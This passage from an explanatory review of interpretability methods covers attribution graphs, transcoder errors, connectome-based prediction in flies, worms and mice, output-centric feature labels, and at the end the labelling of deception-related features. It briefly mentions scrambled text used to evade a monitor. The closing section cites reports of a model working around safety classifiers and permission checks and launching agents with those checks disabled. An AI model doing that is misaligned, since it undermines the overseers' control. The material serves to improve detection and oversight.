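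The omission can mislead someone who is labelling a feature. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose 1945, option B, as the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified B as correct. Further experiments found three features for correct answers that were crucial, apparently because they directed attention. CircuitLens and ADAG have the same gap, so for L12F619 the trace shows the earlier mention but not how the network found it.

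The replacement model is also imperfect. Without error correction, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts. Adding the errors back fixes the output, but nobody can trace what caused the errors. In one test, Claude refused a malware request written with scrambled letters, the kind of unusual text someone might use to evade a monitor. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

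Even accurate values could come from a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. The graphs still have predictive value, since the calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Tracing neurons avoids the transcoder's errors, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

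### Saturation, redundancy and inactive features

Derivatives describe small changes, and a small change can have no effect when a cause is already stronger than it needs to be. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B but can't exceed 1, and both A and B are 1. This table compares ways of measuring their importance:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative × value | 0 | 0 |
| ADAG's approach, with the nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5 |
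| Drop in activation when one is removed | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in activation when both are removed | 1 (together) | 1 (together) |

The ordinary derivative makes both causes look irrelevant. The fixed multiplier avoids this by dividing the activation between them, but neither this split nor removing one cause at a time shows that either would have been enough alone. Finding out what makes the neuron fire requires removing both causes together.

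Real networks contain this kind of backup. If "Austin" is still the most likely answer after the "Dallas Texas" group is removed, other neurons may carry the same information, or the group may not include all the neurons involved.

Graphs also normally omit inactive features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are off. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" reveals these features, but the researcher has to think of making that comparison.

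The choice of inputs limits every trace in a similar way. Many of the passages researchers trace are top-activating, including those in ADAG's locality test and those used for the best CircuitLens scores. Tracing corrects mistakes about what mattered in those passages, but it can't show what drives the feature in passages researchers didn't choose.

### Explanations found in random networks

Several interpretability methods, including some that search for circuits and others that intervene on a network, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that this problem resembles one in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content, because it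 made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would not solve the harder cases. A network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behavior, so incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. The paper recommends running the same analysis on random networks and reporting how many explanations remain possible. The comparison can take little compute, since 20 random networks are enough in principle for a significance level of 1/21, or just under 5%.

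*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the suggestion that researchers should simply develop better methods by arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical corrections. It also cites work in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers had selected for both simplicity and accuracy, so preferring the simplest explanation may not leave only one. The paper exempts exploratory work, which covers some uses of attribution graphs, since Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention.

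As with labels, a plausible trace in a random network can still be correct, because tokens do contribute to the activations of random features.

Birardi and Paulo present their random-feature control as a response to Heap and colleagues' finding that labels score similarly on trained and random networks. The control makes it unlikely that just any set of features could have redirected the answers about state capitals. But it uses random features within a trained network, so it doesn't test whether the same procedure would find convincing groups in an untrained one.

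## How far wiring diagrams have predicted what neurons do

Neuroscientists try to infer what a neuron does from its connections, much as one might infer what a unit in an artificial network does from its weights. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. If the wiring largely determines what a neuron does, researchers with a good enough map should be able to predict what the neuron responds to before recording from it.

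### What a connectome records

To make a connectome, researchers image thin layers of tissue with an electron microscope, trace each neuron from layer to layer, and count the synapses between each pair. The first map of a whole nervous system, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the entire brain of a fruit fly.

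In flies, wiring diagrams now cover far more types of neuron than recordings do. The fly's optic lobe, which processes vision, has more than 200 neuron types of its own. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, notes that physiologists have recorded the visual responses of fewer than 20% of them.

The number of synapses in a connectome is only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers often have to use other evidence, such as which genes the neurons express, to infer whether a synapse excites or inhibits. A connectome also omits each neuron's threshold and response speed, and the effects of neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave. A map of transcoder features with the same gaps would give only a rough size for each virtual weight, often without its sign, and would omit the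 biases.

### Direction selectivity in the retina

In the 1960s, physiologists discovered that some ganglion cells, which carry signals from the retina to the brain, respond strongly to motion in one direction and hardly at all to motion in the opposite, "null" direction. Later recordings showed that these cells receive more inhibition during null-direction motion, mainly from starburst amacrine cells, whose branches spread in every direction. But nobody knew whether the starburst cells on one side made more synapses or just stronger ones.

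Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, recorded from a piece of mouse retina and then traced the wiring in the same piece. They showed moving bars to 634 cells and found 25 direction-selective cells of the type they were studying. They traced six of these and 24 starburst cells, and found 831 probable synapses between the two groups. Starburst cells on the null side supplied 524 of the synapses, and those on the preferred side supplied 41.

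The direction of the starburst branch affected whether a synapse formed, as did the position of the cell. Branches that ran in the null direction were more likely to form a synapse, even when the cell bodies were not lined up that way. The average angle between a connected branch and the ganglion cell's preferred direction was 165°, where 180° would be exactly opposite.

The wiring therefore explained a function that recordings had already identified. Briggman and colleagues needed the recordings because the shape of a ganglion cell's branches doesn't reveal its preferred direction. In a second retina, where no recordings were made, the connected branches were similarly lopsided. Now that the rule is known, the inputs to each cell there suggest which direction it prefers.

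The explanation was also incomplete. In *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) made the starburst branches respond equally to all directions, and the ganglion cells remained almost as selective as before. Starburst cells release both an excitatory and an inhibitory chemical, through synapses with different connection patterns. Excitation and inhibition therefore differ in timing, which is enough to produce direction selectivity by a second mechanism. Briggman and colleagues had counted contacts and presumed that the lopsided ones were inhibitory, so their map could not have distinguished the two mechanisms.

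### Two theories of motion detection in the fly

In the fly, T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, one for each of four directions. There are two classic theories of how such cells detect direction. In the first, the signal from one point in the image is delayed. When something moves in the preferred direction, the delayed signal arrives at the same time as the signal from a neighboring point, which strengthens the response. In the second, delayed inhibition cancels the response to motion in the opposite, or null, direction.

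In 2013, Shin-ya Takemura and colleagues published a wiring diagram of part of this pathway. Researchers had studied the pathway's function for years, but the diagram gave them specific cells to test. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* credits this and related reconstructions with launching a decade of experiments. The reconstructions showed that T4 and T5 receive inputs from different types of neuron at different positions along their branches.

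The first diagram wrongly suggested that T4's two main inputs, Mi1 and Tm3, come from slightly different points in the visual field, which would fit the first theory. Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection*, made a fuller map and could not reproduce the offset. The new map contained wiring that could support either theory. Later voltage measurements in T4 cells favored the second theory, because they showed suppression in the null direction but no strengthening in the preferred direction.

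### A model with the fly's connections

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled in the missing values by training a network to do what the circuit does:

1. They built a network of 45,669 simulated neurons of 64 types and connected two neurons only if the connectome did. This gave about 1.5 million connections.
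2. They took the sign of each connection from data on neurotransmitters and receptors, and made its strength proportional to the number of synapses. Ten synapses from Mi1 to T4 are twice as strong as five, but could be weaker than five from Tm3 to T4, because each pair of cell types has its own unknown multiplier.
3. They trained the 734 remaining unknown numbers so that a decoder could estimate motion in video clips from the network's activity. They used no recordings from real neurons.
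4. They showed the trained network flashes and moving edges, and compared its responses with those in 26 earlier studies.

They trained 50 versions and focused on the ten that did best on the motion task. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types prefer light or dark, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 detects moving bright edges, that T5 detects moving dark ones, and that the cells feeding them aren't selective for direction.

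These recordings existed before the model did, but they were not used to train it, so the agreement is impressive. The choice of training task still depended on knowing the circuit's function. Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to detect motion because experiments had shown that this pathway does so. Choosing a task would be much harder for a circuit whose function is unknown.

Untrained networks with the full connectome and random values for the unknown parameters predicted light and dark preferences well but direction badly. Trained networks did poorly when they had only the connections between cell types, without the detail for individual cells. Predicting light and dark preferences depended mainly on having the signs of the connections, which the electron microscope hadn't supplied.

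Even with the wiring and the task both fixed, the 50 models disagreed about some cells. They fell into three groups for T4c, one of the T4 subtypes:

| T4c's preferred direction in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The group of models that predicted T4c's preferred direction correctly had the lowest error, but the group that predicted the opposite direction was less than 0.4% worse. In that second group, two of T4c's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Measuring T4c's preferred direction in a real fly is therefore enough to reject the wrong models and correct the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9.

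### Predictions that came before recordings

Seung points out that earlier successes in explaining function from structure came after physiologists had identified the function. He therefore chose Dm3, a group of three cell types in the fly's optic lobe that nobody had reported recording from.

Dm3's strongest input by far is Tm1, a cell type with one cell for each point of the compound eye. For each of 1,273 Dm3 cells, Seung mapped which Tm1 cells connect to it and with how many synapses. The maps were typically about four times as long as wide, and those of each of the three Dm3 types lined up with a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Seung predicted that each type responds best to lines at its own orientation. He made similar predictions for three TmY cell types, which exchange connections with Dm3.

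The prediction also relies on earlier recordings, which had shown that each Tm1 cell responds to roughly one point of the eye. Without those recordings, the wiring diagram would show which Tm1 cells drive Dm3, but not what those cells respond to. Similarly, labels based on virtual weights depend on the labels of upstream features.

Predictions can also depend on a neuron's firing threshold, which the wiring doesn't settle. A cell type called LC10ev receives input from two TmY types that prefer different orientations. In a simplified case where each input contributes 1 when active, a threshold of 0.5 would let LC10ev fire for a line at either orientation. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would make it need both inputs, so it might detect corners. Seung suggests that LC10ev may detect corners, but calls this speculation because the threshold is unknown and the cell has other strong inputs.

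Liew (2025) later reported, in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, that ordered maps of orientation can emerge in a model built from the fly connectome. *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) simulates the Dm3–TmY circuit to test whether its wiring is enough for the computations Seung predicted. Simulations can show that a prediction wouldn't work, but recordings from the cells are still needed.

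The broadest test against recordings is *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025), which recorded the visual responses of 43 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from connectomes. The predictions were accurate for some properties, including orientation, but surprisingly poor for receptive field size.

That is encouraging for Seung's main prediction but less so for the details. Seung also predicted that some stimuli beyond the ends of a Dm3 cell's receptive field would strengthen its response but could not trigger one on their own. If the receptive field is longer than the Tm1 map suggests, those stimuli might fall inside it and trigger a response by themselves.

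*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics in the fly visual system* (Currier, 2025), a conference summary of the project, adds that a sum of a cell's inputs, weighted by their connections, describes its response poorly. A cell's strong inputs tend to respond to similar things, and together they have more influence than their share of the synapses suggests. The summary also reports that cell types with similar responses tend to have similar wiring, though the reverse doesn't reliably hold.

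Later experiments have confirmed some predictions made from wiring diagrams. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, gives the example of the predicted effect of neurons that carry signals up to the fly's brain and connect to the giant fiber, a neuron that triggers escape.

### Similar neurons connect in mouse cortex

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the MICrONS project, in which researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then imaged the same region of its brain with an electron microscope to map the wiring.

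Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to compare connected and unconnected pairs of excitatory neurons. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, both within and between layers and visual areas. Some of this could arise because similar neurons lie close together, so the researchers accounted for how close the neurons' branches came. After this adjustment, similarity in what the neurons responded to still predicted connections, but similarity in where their receptive fields lay did not.

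MICrONS recorded neurons' responses before mapping their wiring, and the rule that like connects to like uses responses to predict connections. The rule could also be used in reverse, to suggest that an unrecorded neuron responds to much the same things as its inputs. But it is only a tendency, and it concerns excitatory neurons. In the fly, Seung found that Dm3 cells, which are probably inhibitory, mostly connect to cells that prefer other orientations, so anyone who used the rule to label those cells would get the orientation wrong.

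More detail about the wiring doesn't always improve predictions. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces*, a 2026 preprint, compresses a cortical connectome into a few dimensions that preserve its overall organization. A simple model based on the compressed version explained 68% of the variance in the similarity between neurons' activity, compared with 56% for comparably simple models that used the full connectome. The model was trained on activity, so its predictions don't come from wiring alone.

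### Signals that depart from the worm's wiring

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that the flow of signals between neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* differed from predictions based on anatomy. The worm should be the easiest case, since it has had a wiring diagram for longer than any other animal. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, they used light to activate one neuron at a time and measured how the others responded, which gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons.

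The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* explains that neurons were more likely to respond to each other if a synapse connected them directly, and less likely as the number of synapses separating them increased. But some neurons responded without any anatomical connection to the activated one. For pairs that seemed to communicate this way, responses were weaker in mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides, signaling molecules that can travel outside synapses.

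*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of these "wireless" connections, based on which neurons express each neuropeptide and its receptors. On average, a neuron has more of these possible connections than synaptic ones. But a possible connection may carry little signal, so the count doesn't measure how much of the worm's activity depends on neuropeptides.

Later work by the same team restored some confidence in the synaptic map. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that lets one neuron directly influence another only where the connectome links them, but learns the strength of each link from recordings of worms whose neurons were activated with light. The model predicted responses left out of its training, including some between neurons with no direct synapse, because signals can travel through other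 neurons. Models with a scrambled connectome or no anatomical constraint predicted poorly. Andrew Leifer, who led the work, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

The wiring remains a poor guide to which neurons are active together. Leifer's team found that, outside the pharynx, densely connected clusters of neurons don't match the clusters that respond together. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 modelling study, also found that groups simulated from the wiring differed from those in the measured signals. That comparison is imperfect because the two datasets cover different neurons and the simulation leaves out neuropeptides.

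### One circuit, several behaviors

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in 2013 that even a complete wiring diagram would not be enough to predict a circuit's behavior, because the same circuit can behave in several ways. One example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Its wiring has long been known, but neuromodulators can change its rhythms and even move a neuron from one rhythm to another.

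Flies have similar circuits. Several chemicals, released one after another, control the sequence of movements with which a developing fly sheds its old outer layer. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) identified the neurons that each chemical acts on and found that these targets form layers in a hierarchy, which a map of the synapses alone would not have shown.

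A single label for a neuron in such a circuit may be wrong even if the wiring diagram is perfect. The label would have to include the animal's state, much as a face cell's label has to include the time since the image appeared.

### Many settings for one connectome

Unknown strengths and thresholds would be less of a problem if only one set of values could make the circuit work. Usually, many can. Suppose that a signal passes through neuron A and then neuron B, each of which multiplies it by an unknown amount, and that the task requires an output of 4 for an input of 1:

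| A multiplies by | B multiplies by | Activity of A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

All three rows have the same wiring and do the task perfectly, but they make different predictions for A. Recording A shows which row is right, and therefore what B does.

In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran describes a study of this problem in simulated networks. A "teacher" network stands in for the brain. A "student" network has the same connections but different neuron and synapse parameters, and the researchers train it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The connectome and the task were often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's.

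In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found that training student networks on recordings of a few neurons let them predict the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but only when the students were given the connectome. The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, not on how many neurons it has. A large network whose neurons mostly rise and fall together in a few patterns may therefore need few recordings.

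This fits the results from animals. One measurement of T4c was enough to choose between groups of fly models, and the worm's connectome became much more useful once researchers fitted the connection strengths to recordings.

### What changes in an artificial network

Lappalainen and colleagues used small artificial networks to test how much it matters that connection strengths are unknown. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its connections and its task. When they knew only which neurons were connected, the median correlation between true and predicted activity was 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 if 80% did. Adding a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density.

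Researchers with full access to a language model know the exact strength and sign of every connection and the threshold of every unit, and they can record every unit. Nothing outside the computation acts on the units the way neuropeptides act on neurons in the worm. Researchers can therefore easily predict activity from wiring in artificial networks.

But a model can predict a unit's activity without describing what drives it. Lappalainen and colleagues' model could simulate T4, yet they still had to examine the currents entering the cell to find that delayed inhibition from Mi4 accounts for much of its direction selectivity. Researchers studying language models can already compute a unit's activity, but they also have to work out what drives it. They can test their ideas quickly, though. Dunefsky and colleagues could check their guesses about transcoder features immediately, whereas Seung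 had to leave his predictions for physiologists to check.

The units of a wiring diagram are less certain in an artificial network than in a brain. A neuron exists even if an anatomist traces it incorrectly or not at all, whereas a transcoder's features are part of an approximation that researchers trained.

Large weights also need to be treated differently in transcoders than in the fly. In Currier and Clandinin's recordings, strong connections were especially informative about what a fly neuron does. But some of the largest virtual weights between transcoder features are interference weights, so relying on a feature's strongest connections could produce the wrong label.

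Attention creates a milder version of Bargmann and Marder's problem. Depending on the attention pattern, one feature can drive another strongly in one prompt and not at all in the next, even if the first feature is equally active in both. Researchers can read the attention pattern for each prompt, which is much easier than measuring every neuromodulator in a living brain, but a feature's label based on one pattern may still be wrong under another.

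## What a feature's downstream effects add to its label

We can know everything that makes a unit fire and still not know what the network uses it for. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) showed this in *Network model of shape-from-shading* with a small network that estimates how a surface curves from its shading. In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) report that the network had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units that represented the direction and sign of the curvature. After about 40,000 training trials on 2,000 images, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

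The training images contained no sharp boundaries, so the network had no edges to detect. Most of the hidden units still developed oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells in V1, and anyone who mapped them with bars of light would have labeled them edge or bar detectors.

The connections to the output units showed what the hidden units did. Some units indicated the direction in which the surface curved most, and others distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones. A few, with round receptive fields, seemed to carry the ratio between the surface's largest and smallest curvatures. Lehky and Sejnowski call a unit's connections to later stages its projective field.

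Better evidence about what drove the hidden units would not have helped, because the researchers already knew every weight into each unit, and those weights also looked like an edge detector's. The result shows that the receptive fields of simple cells in V1 are compatible with computing shape from shading, not that the cells compute it. Interpreting the projective fields also depended on knowing what the output units stood for, which the researchers had decided themselves. In a language model, the final outputs are tokens, which need no labels. But if a feature acts mainly through later features, interpreting its effects requires labels for those features, just as interpreting its causes requires labels for upstream features.

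### Labels from promoted tokens

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al.) compares labels based on top-activating inputs with labels based on two kinds of evidence about outputs.

Vocabulary projection, the counterpart of a de-embedding, rescales the feature's decoder vector as the model would and calculates its dot product with every token's output vector. If the rescaled decoder vector is (1, 2) and the output vectors for "war" and "price" are (0.5, 1.5) and (1, −0.5), the scores are 3.5 and 0, so the feature promotes "war". A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

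In the other method, steering, the researchers run 32 short random passages through the model while holding the feature at a high value, and record which tokens' scores change most. Steering includes effects that pass through later layers, whereas vocabulary projection covers only the direct path from the feature to the output. This probably explains why labels from vocabulary projection did worse for features in early layers.

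One feature in the paper fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes talk of war when active. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is an adequate label, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on words such as "Election" and "Inauguration" and promotes "day", "month" and "year", as in "election year".

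Such cases are fairly common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the labels from top-activating inputs and from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that passed both tests described below. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the vocabulary-projection label named a broader concept. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

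### The input test and the output test

The input test checks whether a label predicts what activates the feature. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature if the label is correct and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate it more strongly on average.

The output test checks whether the label describes the feature's effect. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers hold the feature at four strengths, which gives 12 short texts. They do the same with two random features. A language model judge then picks which of the three sets the label fits, and guessing would be right 33% of the time.

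Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 9,600 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This table gives the percentages of labels that passed the input test and the output test, in that order. GPT-2 showed similar trends.

| Source of the label | Gemma, residual stream | Gemma, MLP | Llama, residual stream | Llama Instruct, neurons |
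|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating inputs | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Steering | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, evidence combined | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

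Input evidence mostly did better on the input test and output evidence on the output test, but the margins differed between the tests. The paper mentions margins of up to 15–30 points. In these averages, only the input test on Gemma's MLP features has gaps that large (28 and 29.5 points). On the output test, the better of the two output methods beat top-activating inputs by 5 to 9 points in three columns and by only 0.2 in the Llama residual stream, where vocabulary projection did clearly worse.

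The result for Gemma's MLP features is more worrying. Given labels from top-activating inputs, the judge recognized what these features did only 35.1% of the time, hardly better than chance. The figure for the Llama neurons was only slightly higher, at 36.9%. The test partly explains these low scores, since even the best labels for Gemma's MLP features reached only 49.9%, and a feature with a weak effect gives the judge little to recognize.

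Input-test scores are hard to compare between sparse-autoencoder features and neurons. A sparse-autoencoder feature can easily stay at zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure, while a neuron nearly always has some activation. The low scores for Llama's sparse-autoencoder features therefore don't mean that their labels are worse than those of its neurons.

For Gemma, labels based on all three kinds of evidence did better on both tests than labels based on any one kind. The results for Llama were more mixed, and vocabulary projection alone best described the neurons' effect on the output. The improvement on the input test may come partly from longer labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a more detailed label gives the language model more chances to write a sentence containing at least one token that activates the feature.

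Input scores can't replace output scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a result from Paulo and colleagues in which several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score. One practical response is to let the labeller examine both a feature's inputs and its effects on the output. *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes an agent that can look up the tokens a feature promotes and steer the feature before choosing a label.

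A feature's output effects can also suggest inputs that might activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had never fired on Neuronpedia's dataset and built 1,600 prompts for each from the tokens it promoted or suppressed. Of the residual-stream features, 62% fired on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. Activation on such a prompt proves that a feature isn't dead, but it is little evidence of when the feature would fire in real text.

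### A feature that acts several words later

Promoted tokens describe a feature's immediate push on the output, but some effects come later. To find them, Golimblevskaia and colleagues have the model write 15 more tokens after a feature's strongest activation, then calculate the feature's contribution to each one:

contribution = activation × (decoder vector · path to the output · output vector of the token)

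The path is a matrix describing how the later layers pass on the feature's signal, with attention held fixed as in an attribution graph.

Feature L21F91, in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, fires on "on" and on certain verbs. A reader who saw only its activations might label it "the word 'on'" or dismiss it as a mixture. Its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", and the two kinds of input have little in common except that the model is likely to write such phrases after them. In one example, the text breaks off after "shall be conducted on", and the feature contributes to "the basis of". In another, someone has proposed a new mechanism, and the feature contributes to "based on" in the model's next sentence.

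Features in later layers mostly influence the first new token, and features in early layers rarely contribute directly to the output. Measuring effects on later tokens takes a lot of compute, because each new token requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

### Combining causes and effects

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) combines a unit's receptive and projective fields into one number per input, called the unit's contribution. In the simplest version, this is the unit's activation times the output's sensitivity to it, the same product that ADAG uses for output contributions. Melander and colleagues usually average that sensitivity over ten steps, because a single derivative is noisy.

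Suppose two units both have an activation of 5. If the sensitivity is +0.4 for one and −0.6 for the other, their contributions are +2 and −3. Ranking them by activation would treat them as equal, although one supports the network's answer and the other opposes it. In ResNet-50, the researchers found highly active units that inhibited the output in this way. They also found that fewer channels (filters applied across the whole image) contributed substantially to the output than were substantially active, so many active channels had little effect on the answer.

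They then trained sparse autoencoders on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. These groups matched ImageNet's classes better than groups based on activations did. Part of that advantage is built in, because the researchers calculated contributions to the class the network ranked first, so the contributions carry information about that class. In a fairer test, the researchers removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most associated with black widow spiders. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, and accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Across all classes, contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than activations did.

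### Steering with a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) label visual features without example images. They use models in which an image encoder feeds a language model. They give the encoder a plain white image, add one feature's decoder vector at every position, ask the language model what it sees, and use its answer as the label.

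Their main tests concern what activates the feature, which puts labels based on its effects at a disadvantage. In one test, an image generator draws pictures from the label, and the score is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. For Gemma 3, labels from steering alone scored 0.675, compared with 0.791 for labels from the top five images with heatmaps. Steering the feature while showing those five images raised the score to 0.838. InternVL3, the second model tested, gave the same ranking. Random vectors of the same length did much worse than real features, so the language model wasn't just inventing plausible descriptions.

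Steering avoided a common mistake in labels based on top images, which was to name an animal when the feature represented the background. For one feature, the top images produced the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. For Gemma 3, labels from top images with heatmaps made this mistake 125 times, and labels from steering never did. Hiding everything except the active regions reduced the count to 23, so much of the problem came from showing the whole photograph. The mistake is presumably rarer among features in general, because the researchers chose these 300 for the large difference between the two methods' scores.

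The more similar the two methods' labels were, the better the label from top images generally scored. A researcher with thousands of features could therefore start by checking those whose labels disagree.

### Why effects can mislead

In normal use, the encoder never processes a white image with one feature added at every position. The output test has the same weakness, since it forces a feature on after "I think", where it would usually be off. Too little steering has no effect and too much ruins the text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount. This makes features easier to compare, but the test conditions are still unusual.

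The business feature illustrates what steering can miss. Suppose that it adds 2 to the model's score for "war" wherever it is active, with these invented starting probabilities:

| Text so far | Probability of "war" without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| "The tariffs started a trade" | 20% | 65% |
| "I think" | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The push is identical in both texts, but it changes the likely next word only in the first. A researcher who steered much harder after "I think" might get paragraphs about battles and label the feature "war", although the feature may never cause the model to write about battles in practice.

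Setting the feature to zero on text where it is already active stays closer to normal use, but other features can compensate and hide the effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low faithfulness scores of transcoder features to this redundancy and suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a label, because the label may correctly describe an effect that other features can replace.

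A feature can also have different effects on different inputs. In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels that raised the score of the network's chosen class in some parts of an image tended to lower it about as much in others. Melander and colleagues found something similar in a model of the retina, where the pattern that drove an output cell changed with the combination of active upstream units. Averaging over inputs could make such a unit look unimportant because opposite effects can cancel. Grouping the inputs first (CircuitLens groups them by cause) and measuring the effect within each group would help distinguish a unit with no effect from one with opposite effects.

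Finally, methods based on promoted tokens can only describe what tokens can express. A feature that tracks position in a text may have a clear role in the computation without favoring any particular word. A language model could still generate a label from something in that feature's list of promoted tokens.

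## Labelling safety-relevant features

A wrong "deception" label can do much more damage than a "Polish surnames" label on a feature that also fires on Ukrainian ones. A developer might release a model because its "deception" feature didn't fire in testing, or spend weeks investigating a harmless model because the feature fires on spy novels. Safety-relevant labels are also harder to get right, because the behavior they name rarely appears in the text that researchers use to write them.

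### Text about lying

Most of that text comes from web pages, books and news. It contains many examples of people lying to each other, but almost none of the model under study misleading its own user. A feature's top-activating inputs could therefore suggest the label "deception" because it responds to every passage about deception, even if the feature has nothing to do with whether the model is deceiving anyone. Some machine-written labels name the kind of text they came from. For example, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested features of Gemma 2 with labels such as "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts".

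Searching the model's own conversations helps only if they contain enough examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during use inside the company, the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so we would expect at most one case in a random sample of 10,000.

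The label also has to hold in situations missing from the collected examples, since the most dangerous deception may well happen there. Someone may also try to make the label fail, for example with the single-token changes that Li and colleagues used to switch features off.

### Base rates

Suppose that a behavior occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and that a feature fires in 90% of those and in 1% of the rest. A million conversations would contain 100 cases, and the feature would fire in 90 of them. It would also fire in 9,999 of the other 999,900:

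share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

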